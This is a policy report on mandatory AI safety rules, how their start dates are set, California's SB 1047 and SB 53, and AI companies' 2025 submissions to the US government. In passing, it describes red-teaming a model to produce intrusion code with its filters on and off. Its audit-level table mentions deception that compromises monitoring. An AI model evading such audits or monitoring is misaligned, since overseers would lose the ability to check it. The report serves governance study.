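# What AI companies say about mandatory safety rules and when they should start

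## What the obligations are and how a law sets their start date

Mandatory AI safety rules are laws that require AI developers to have their safety work checked, to search their systems for dangerous behaviour, or to protect particular users such as children. The companies that would have to obey these laws help write them by sending legislators letters, consultation responses and policy papers proposing what a rule should require and when it should start. Lawmakers then have to work out what the companies want, why, and how far to rely on what they say.

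A rule's start date can matter as much as its content. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. A rule postponed by two years may therefore first apply to models its drafters never had in mind. The same fact can also be used to argue for delay, since a rule fixed early may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

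### Audits, red-teaming and child-safety rules

A third-party audit is a check by an outside body on whether a developer meets stated safety requirements. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require AI companies to undergo one. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable AI models, and laws define them by training compute, revenue or spending. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that the documented process works. It identifies similar audit duties in the EU's Digital Services Act and in a South Carolina law on online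 services for children.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find dangerous behaviour before others do. A law might require a developer to give outside testers three weeks with a new model before release. The testers would try to make it write working code for breaking into a computer, first with the safety filters on and then with them off. As in penetration testing in computer security, testers chain small weaknesses together instead of working down a checklist. Results depend heavily on the testers' skill, so a law that requires red-teaming without specifying who does it may achieve little.

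Child-safety rules apply to chatbots that minors use. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), for example, proposes that federal law require a chatbot to pause and show crisis resources when a user raises suicide or self-harm. It would also require regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person and ban game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use. Because these rules govern what the product does, anyone with an account can check compliance with some of them, whereas an audit examines records and decisions inside the company that outsiders cannot see.

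### What an audit of an AI developer consists of

A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own published safety process. A substantive audit checks whether the model or its safeguards are good enough by an outside standard. If a developer promises in its safety framework, its published plan for finding and limiting severe risks, to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the procedural auditor checks that the tests took place and that the right people signed off. The substantive auditor checks whether the tests could have found the danger and whether the company set its limit in the right place. A company that follows a poor framework can therefore pass a procedural audit.

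Procedural audits need a framework to check against, and many leading developers have one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Independent evaluation is looser than either kind of audit. An outside body tests a model or assesses its risks and gives its own judgement, whether or not any requirement exists. Governments do this too. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found before release by the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing advanced AI.

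In practice, people use these words loosely. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* observes that many different activities go by that name. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* uses "third-party assessment" for any case in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, describes a modest version in which developers choose when to bring assessors in and how deep they go. One purpose it lists is confirmation, which means reviewing how the developer carried out its own tests. Work by an outside firm can even count as internal audit, since *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists handing the whole job to an external provider as one option. A company's support for outside assessment therefore doesn't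 show which of these activities it would accept as a legal duty.

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of what an audit could involve. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI to argue for independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). An audit in the paper's sense combines verification and evaluation. Verification checks specific claims, such as how much computing power was used to train a model. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. The audit relies on deep access to information that the company does not publish. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

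Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the others. A developer may control its public chatbot well while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. It may also change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. Deeper audits can rule out more of these problems, and the paper grades audit depth in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

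| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the system's internals, training logs, decision records, interviews with staff | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
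| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model and process, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat the company's internal tests and confirm that staff followed the release rules. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

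The levels measure how sure the auditor can be, not whether the audit is procedural or substantive. A law that requires only "an annual audit" specifies neither the level nor the type. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users. The paper names METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first audits to reach AAL-1.

### How a law controls timing

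Legislators can set a start date in several ways, and a single law can use all of them. The table shows how each would work in a hypothetical law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and undergo audits.

| Device | What it does | In the invented law |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Makes the text law, often before companies have to do anything | 1 July 2027 |
| Application date | Sets the day from which a duty binds companies | Developers publish a framework from 1 January 2028 |
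| Phase-in by duty | Starts some duties later than others | Yearly procedural audits from 1 January 2029 |
| Phase-in by size | Gives smaller companies longer | Procedural audits from 1 January 2030 for developers with revenue under $500 million |
| Grace period | Postpones fines while the duty already applies | No fines in the first six months of each duty |
| Conditional start | Makes the application date depend on something else being ready | Substantive audits begin six months after the standards agency publishes a technical standard |
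| Long-stop date | Sets the latest date for a duty with a conditional start | Substantive audits begin on 1 January 2031 at the latest |

A large developer that has arranged no audit by February 2029 breaks this law but faces no penalty until July. If the agency publishes its standard on 1 March 2029, substantive audits begin on 1 September 2029. If the agency is still drafting at the end of 2030, they begin on 1 January 2031 even without a standard. Without the 2031 backstop, whoever controls the pace of the standard would also control when the duty starts. Google's proposal has no such backstop. Under it, substantive audits would begin once a new industry-funded regulator, with industry representatives on its board, has adopted standards.

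Actual laws combine these devices. In Illinois, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027 and audits a year later. Skadden adds that a company that later crosses the size threshold gets 90 days to comply. A company can therefore get more time without asking for a "delay", through a higher revenue threshold, a longer grace period or a condition in place of a fixed date.

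### Arguments for delay

Companies most often say that no standards exist yet, and without them an auditor has nothing to measure a model against. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, agree that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that even well-studied tests often fail to measure what their designers intended. The argument would be stronger if competent auditors reached different verdicts on the same evidence, and weaker if a usable standard already existed or if the companies asking for time were themselves delaying the standard. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body in September 2026. The argument applies much less to procedural audits, which measure a company against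 its own framework.

A second complaint is that there are too few qualified auditors. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, but found that firms offering independent checks made up a relatively small part of it. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that providers struggle to find qualified people and that the UK's national accreditation body has not accredited the existing certifications. The severity of the shortage depends on how many companies need an auditor, so a duty on a dozen frontier developers would strain the supply far less than a duty on every business that uses AI.

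Arguments about cost depend on a similar comparison. Half a million dollars may be trivial for the largest developers but serious for a small one, so the useful figure is the audit's price as a share of the smallest covered company's revenue. Staff time and delayed product launches would add to the cost, while automation or shared tools would reduce it.

Another reason given for delay is that the evidence about the harms themselves is weak. Google cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that governments can do harm by regulating a new technology either too soon or too late. Evidence that early laws missed their target would support waiting. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives a possible example, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change much of what employers did. Well-documented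 incidents would count against waiting, as would signs that companies hold the missing evidence and won't release it until a law requires them to.

Foreign competition also comes up often. Google's paper refers to "speed to market in a global race", and Brundage and colleagues observe that independent assessment is less common in China. To support the argument, a company would have to show that audits held back releases or drove investment abroad. The argument is weaker where foreign developers must meet the same duty to sell in the same market.

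Lastly, companies object to conflicting laws, and some ask for a pause until one government sets the rule. In the United States, this objection usually becomes an argument for preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Two duties that no company could meet at once would be strong evidence for the objection, and duplicate audits would be weaker evidence. However, DWT describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised. OpenAI has endorsed that common model as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

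### Arguments for starting early

Supporters of early start dates first point to the harm that occurs before a duty takes effect. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a 1937 drug, sulfanilamide, had killed more than 100 people. To apply this argument to AI, supporters must show that harms would occur between the early and late dates and that the duty would prevent them. Prevention is harder to show. For example, an AAL-1 audit would miss a danger that the company hid, so starting such audits earlier would not prevent the resulting harm.

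An opposite reading of the auditor shortage is that auditors train and hire only once a law guarantees them customers. Growth in the number of auditors soon after a legislature sets a date would support this reading, while long queues and rushed, shallow audits at the deadline would count against it. Brundage and colleagues want demand to make the market grow, but warn that requiring the impossible encourages corner-cutting.

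The remaining argument is that rules become harder to add later, once companies have grown and built their products without them. One way to test this is to count how many postponed duties took effect as written and how many were narrowed or dropped. Aviation offers some evidence against the argument, because US safety standards rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon collision of 1956. Supporters of early action would say this proves their point, because people died before the standards improved.

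### Submissions, trade associations and lobbying

A submission is a document in which a company or trade association tells a government what it wants a rule to contain. Submissions include consultation responses, letters on a bill and published policy proposals such as Google's paper. A safety framework does not count, because in it a company describes what it will do and does not ask the government for anything.

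A company's own statement may differ from its association's letter, because the association speaks for members with different products and budgets and tends towards what the most reluctant of them can accept. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the technology lobby fought the Illinois audit bill without Anthropic and OpenAI. The same article says that New York passed an audit requirement, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Lobbying in meetings is harder to trace, and published letters may not reveal who asked for such a change.

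Submissions also influence which harms legislators debate. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google "is helping define what counts as an AI problem". The plan separates national-security risks, which would get a dedicated regulator and audits, from the everyday harms of chatbots, which it leaves mainly to existing or amended law. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence and self-harm among the risks to be audited. A legislator who accepted Google's division would have decided whether audits cover those harms before discussing when the rules should start.

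Other participants have interests too. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. AVERI exists to promote audits. But companies hold most of the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they chose.

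A company's submission is good evidence of what it is willing to ask for in public. It is weaker evidence of what a duty would cost or how long compliance would take, because the company benefits from a high estimate and holds the records that could correct it. Its claims deserve more weight when they come with something an outsider can check, such as an auditor's quote, an engineering schedule or the name of the missing standard.

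## California's 2024 and 2025 bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 and 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The same Assembly committee had added a mandatory third-party audit to each bill. SB 1047 still included the audit when Newsom vetoed it, but legislators removed it from SB 53 before the final vote.

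### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill was aimed at future models, because its computing threshold was roughly ten times the amount used to train any existing model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing.

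Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for repeat offences, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis that also describes the vetoed bill.

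The audit was optional at first. In early June 2024, the bill required a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to set up a voluntary scheme for accrediting auditors. The committee then made audits compulsory, so that from 1 January 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The late text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* replaced the certificate with a yearly independent audit, starting two years earlier, on 1 January 2026. A likely reason for the earlier date is that amendments in August abolished the Frontier Model Division, so developers no longer had to wait for it to accredit auditors.

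### Objections to the content and to the timing

Most objections concerned what the bill required. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". It also objected that developers could be liable for harm that other people caused with their models. Meta raised a similar objection about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator argued that the bill would burden start-ups, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said it would entrench the largest AI companies.

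Some of these complaints were specific enough for legislators to act on. The bill originally exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but a developer had to claim the exemption before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The committee agreed that the exemption made no sense and removed it, so every developer of a covered model had the full set of duties. The Chamber also complained that developers could not shut down copies they had given away, so the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls.

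Two objections were about timing. The first, which Meta raised, was that the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, repeated it in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), criticising the bill's "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards". This objection had some force, because the June text required tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and no agreed set of tests could provide that in 2024.

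The other timing objection was that California should leave the matter to Congress. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that frontier AI raises national security questions that call for federal rules. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and founders out of California. Eight Democratic members of Congress also urged Newsom to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government. Because Congress had set itself no deadline, asking California to wait for Congress amounted to asking for an indefinite delay. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, still describes states as legislating without a federal framework.

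In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new a field for a state agency to prescribe methods in advance, because the agency might choose the wrong ones. It wanted the state to penalise developers mainly after a catastrophe, with the quality of a company's safety protocol affecting its liability. It also wanted the Frontier Model Division removed from the bill, but did not ask for a later start date.

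Wiener's August amendments met much of this request. They removed the division, sharply limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar legal standard, "reasonable care". Anthropic did not get everything, since the attorney general could still act against an imminent threat and the bill kept a Board of Frontier Models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained critical.

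### The veto and the expert report

In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, Newsom accepted little of the case for waiting. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even if no one used the system in a high-risk setting.

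One of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 concerned timing. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about how their capabilities were developing. He did not object to the annual audit or its start date in his veto message.

Newsom then commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report argued that evidence-based policy need not wait for observed harm, because governments can also rely on modelling, simulation and experience with other technologies.

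In two of the working group's historical cases, companies knew about dangers before the public did. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and energy companies' internal simulations predicted serious future harms from their products. The working group argued that, in the energy case, independent assessment could have given policymakers reliable evidence in time to limit the damage. These cases support early disclosure and outside scrutiny more strongly than they support an early ban on releasing a model, because governments lacked information that the companies already had.

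The report also gave the bill's opponents material to cite. It advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what existing technologies such as search engines already create. It treated computing power as, at best, an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. People who commented on the draft said that outside evaluators lacked standards, a mature science of measurement and access to the models. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted the passages on marginal risk and computing power in its 2025 letter, while the committee relied on those about outside assessment.

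### How SB 53 gained and lost its audit

SB 53 began largely as a bill to protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Wiener expanded it in July 2025, after the working group reported. The expanded version would require large developers to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it set no safety standard for models to meet before release, and it required no audit.

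The committee added an audit requirement on 16 July. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell. The auditor would have access to any material reasonably necessary for the work, and would have to send a summary to the attorney general within 30 days of finishing. The audit was procedural. Companies would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

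The committee chose 2030 because the auditing market was immature. It called the delay a "four-year runway" and argued that government should help create useful markets that would not grow by themselves. It did not explain why auditors needed four years when its 2024 amendments had allowed about three. It also did not set a milestone, such as a number of qualified firms, that could have brought the date forward.

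A summary of the bill as it stood on 2 September, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists no audit requirement. On 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the audit's removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It lists two outright opponents, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (whose members include Google and Meta) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

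The committee did not record which of these groups asked for the audit's removal. The California Chamber of Commerce's July letter does not show this either, because it discusses the text from before the committee added the audit. The letter does show that several other changes closely followed the trade associations' requests.

| Request in the Chamber's July letter | Bill in September 2025 |
|---|---|
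| Combine overlapping definitions of dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk | Folds dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk |
| Do not let the attorney general decide alone which developers the law covers | Removes that power; the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature |
| Let developers rely on the model cards they already publish | Accepts a model card that contains the required information |
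| Penalise false statements only if the developer meant to mislead or was reckless | Exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time |
| Do not define contractors as employees | Removes contractors from the whistleblower protections |

The last change went further than the Chamber's letter, which had suggested a separate legal term that would cover both employees and contractors. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The $100 million threshold had come from a policy proposal Anthropic published in July.

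The public had little time to respond. The September text dates from the 5th, and the committee held its hearing on the 11th. The Assembly passed the bill on the 12th and the Senate on the 13th, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. The hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

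### Where the companies ended up

Anthropic supported SB 53 and was the only frontier developer the committee named on either side in September. It endorsed the version without the audit requirement, so its support doesn't show whether it would have accepted audits starting in 2030.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they followed the EU's code for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, and has since endorsed the approach that California shares with New York and Illinois. Meta called the law a positive step. Google did not campaign for the bill under its own name, and its trade association was still asking for changes in the final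 week.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, giving developers about three months to prepare. That was feasible because most large developers had already published safety frameworks, and the law let them decide what those frameworks should contain.

### The start date of one duty

The annual audit shows how much a single duty changed over the fifteen months from June 2024 to September 2025.

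| Bill and version | What the developer must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | Nothing; may use an accredited auditor | None |
| SB 1047, committee amendments of June 2024 | Obtain an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model | 1 January 2028 |
| SB 1047, late text, 2024 | Hire an auditor every year to check compliance with the bill's safety duties | 1 January 2026 |
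| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Disclose how far it uses outside evaluators, and publish their results | No audit; disclosure once the law takes effect |
| SB 53, committee amendments of 16 July 2025 | Hire an auditor every year to check compliance with its own protocol | 1 January 2030 |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments | No audit; disclosure from 1 January 2026 |

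A developer large enough to be covered by every version of the bills would have had about fifteen months between the governor's decision and the start of the audit duty under the late text of SB 1047, and more than four years under the July 2025 version of SB 53. The law that Newsom signed does not require it to hire an auditor.

The SB 53 audit, which had the latest start date, would also have been easier than the audit in the late version of SB 1047. The SB 53 auditor would only have compared the company's conduct with its published promises. The late SB 1047 audit covered the bill's own safety duties, so an auditor might have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care against catastrophe. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, if the state had accredited no auditors by 2028, no developer could have obtained the certificate it needed to release a model, and the text provided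 no fallback.

### Was SB 1047 premature?

The claim is weak for the safety protocol. In May 2024, months before the legislature's final vote on SB 1047, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that included adopting safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories. The companies had thus already promised much of what this part of the bill required. A year later, several of them accepted SB 53, which made safety frameworks compulsory at three months' notice. Their objection in 2024 had been to a state-imposed standard of care backed by large penalties.

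The newer state bills suggest that the disagreement was about the content of SB 1047's duties rather than their timing. CSIS finds no shutdown duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, and SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. If these duties had only needed more time, legislators could have kept them with later start dates. The companies' later conduct also doesn't support the claim that the shutdown duty merely came too early. However, the omission of these duties doesn't show that they were unwise.

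The claim is strongest for the audit, at least for the 2026 date. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only the most limited grade of audit was available in January 2026, and an auditor starting then would have struggled to say whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Supporters of the bill could answer that audits were shallow partly because no law required companies to give auditors access.

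Immaturity does much less to explain why the SB 53 audit was dropped, since that audit needed no outside technical standard, applied to only a handful of companies and would not have begun until 2030. Some opponents may have feared that a procedural audit would later expand into a substantive one, or may have wanted to avoid the cost and exposure. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, the date the California committee first chose in June 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry campaign against the Illinois audits.

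## What companies told the US government in 2025

In early 2025, while SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill, the White House asked for advice on federal AI policy. President Trump had ordered officials in January to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The Office of Science and Technology Policy took comments until 15 March and published 10,068 of them. The administration wanted a plan that would sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the government web page that hosts the comments.

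The government asked for priority actions, not for views on when safety duties should begin, so a company may have left out a start date only because the question didn't call for one. The submissions are therefore better evidence of what companies wanted most than of what they would have refused.

### Testing, audits and state laws in the submissions

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies share what they knew about risks and let federal agencies test their models, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. It suggested that a reworked AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed CAISI that June, could run the partnership. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress can override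 state laws, so the Action Plan could recommend these protections but not grant them.

Anthropic (2025) came closest to proposing a binding duty. It wrote that developers should have to test their systems for critical national security risks if there is evidence of such risks. The government would first need the ability to produce and weigh that evidence. Anthropic therefore asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have the standards agency NIST develop national security tests, and give federal testers access to classified computers.

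Anthropic proposed a conditional start with no final deadline, so the duty would never begin if the government never built its testing capacity. Yet Anthropic expected dramatic advances in AI's biological and cyber capabilities within two to four years, and AI that could match Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026. It also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. A supporter of early rules could have cited Anthropic's findings to argue that the condition was close to being met.

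Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support overriding state laws that affect frontier models. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations and help a private evaluation industry grow. It also proposed "test once, run everywhere", under which a developer would work with its home government on a narrow set of tests and other countries would accept the results. That would spare companies duplicate testing, but other countries would not correct for weaknesses in the home government's tests. Google did not propose audits, though it accepted them in its 2026 paper. Neither Google nor Anthropic mentioned red-teaming by name.

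*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), describes the positions of Meta, Microsoft and several investors. Meta asked for federal preemption and warned that differing state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment". It also argued that openly available models become safer because many outsiders can inspect them. Such inspection gives nobody the power to make Meta fix the problems they find. Microsoft favoured voluntary frameworks and proper funding for NIST. It also wanted stronger protection against AI fraud, according to Axios (2025).

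IBM gave the clearest statement on audits quoted in the Harvard paper, preferring voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and opposed imposing safeguards before there was evidence of misuse. It objected to compliance rules based on "the math that an engineer uses", a description that fits the computing threshold in SB 1047.

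Six of the largest developers also submitted views through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Response* (2025) called the science of AI safety "still nascent" and supported voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after release. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, but the Forum's submission does not include the conditional testing duty from Anthropic's own submission, sent eight days earlier.

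| Organisation | Outside testing and audits | State laws | Date or condition for binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing with federal agencies | Override rules on frontier model security | None in its preemption proposal |
| Anthropic | Build government testing capacity; possibly require testing later | Not mentioned | Evidence of critical national security risk, once the government can judge it |
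| Google | Voluntary evaluations led by the Commerce Department and NIST | Override laws affecting frontier models | None |
| Meta | Public scrutiny of open models | Override | None reported |
| Microsoft | Voluntary frameworks; funding for NIST | None reported | None reported |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposes compliance regimes for developers | Federal government should take the lead | Act against misuse once it occurs |
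| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary evaluations by government experts | Not mentioned | None |

The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz follow Carvão and colleagues.

Several companies cited competition with China to support their requests. OpenAI argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that the US lead was narrowing. If state laws are harder to enforce against Chinese companies, even a duty that covers foreign developers would fall mostly on domestic firms. However, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for the same policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek, so the competition may have strengthened their case but did not prompt their requests.

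### Studies of the comments

Carvão and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the 10,068 comments by type of organisation and to assign each one up to two of six outlooks. An "accelerationist", for example, wants fast development and little regulation, while a "safety advocate" prioritises preventing catastrophic risks. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, large technology companies wrote 16, smaller technology companies and investors wrote 249, and "civil society" wrote 9,318. They also read 45 submissions closely.

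The paper found that industry mostly wanted American leadership, new infrastructure and a single set of light federal rules. Civil society groups asked for bias audits, legal remedies for people harmed by AI, and public oversight, and tended to welcome state experiments. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. The model assigned only one outlook to each of 463 civil society comments. These comments were mostly hostile to AI. Many described training on copyrighted work as theft, and some called for AI development to stop.

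The study's civil society category includes trade associations, governments and companies such as JPMorgan Chase as well as individuals, so the totals are not a comparison of industry with the public. The contrast between the two sides depends more on the 45 close readings.

The labels are also less certain than the counts suggest. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of organisation types and 85% of outlooks, but two models can make the same mistake. The close reading was also inexact in places. Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as advocating mandatory evaluations, although Anthropic had made them conditional on evidence. They also quote Anthropic as warning that one stolen model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that a theft "could significantly harm" it.

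*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the letters with the finished Action Plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. Individuals wrote most about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The Plan mainly matched the private sector's concerns.

That match does not prove that the companies' letters changed the Plan. The president had called for fewer burdens on AI companies in January, before anyone had submitted a comment, so the administration and the companies may already have agreed.

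Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined how much evidence commenters cite. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared groups, adjusting for comment length.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many, universities 2.4 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a possible division of labour between companies and the associations that represent them. They also found that 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made more than half of all self-citations.

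Tran and colleagues think the low figure for businesses conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. It gives officials a reason to press a company that asks for more time on the grounds that the evidence is weak. However, citation counts do not measure the quality of an argument. A company can give officials its own useful test results without citing anything, and the researchers did not examine which claims commenters used each source to support.

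Studies like these can show who took part, what they wrote about and what kinds of sources they used. They work poorly for questions of timing, because they can give the same label to an unconditional demand for testing and a demand for testing after the government has gathered evidence. Their results also depend on who chose to comment. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government asked for comments.

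### Preemption as a question of order

A request for preemption also bears on when safety rules apply, because state duties could end before federal ones begin. If Congress overrode state AI laws on 1 January 2026 and a federal audit duty started on 1 January 2029, then for three years neither state nor federal law would require developers to undergo an audit. If Congress never passed the federal duty, the gap would be permanent.

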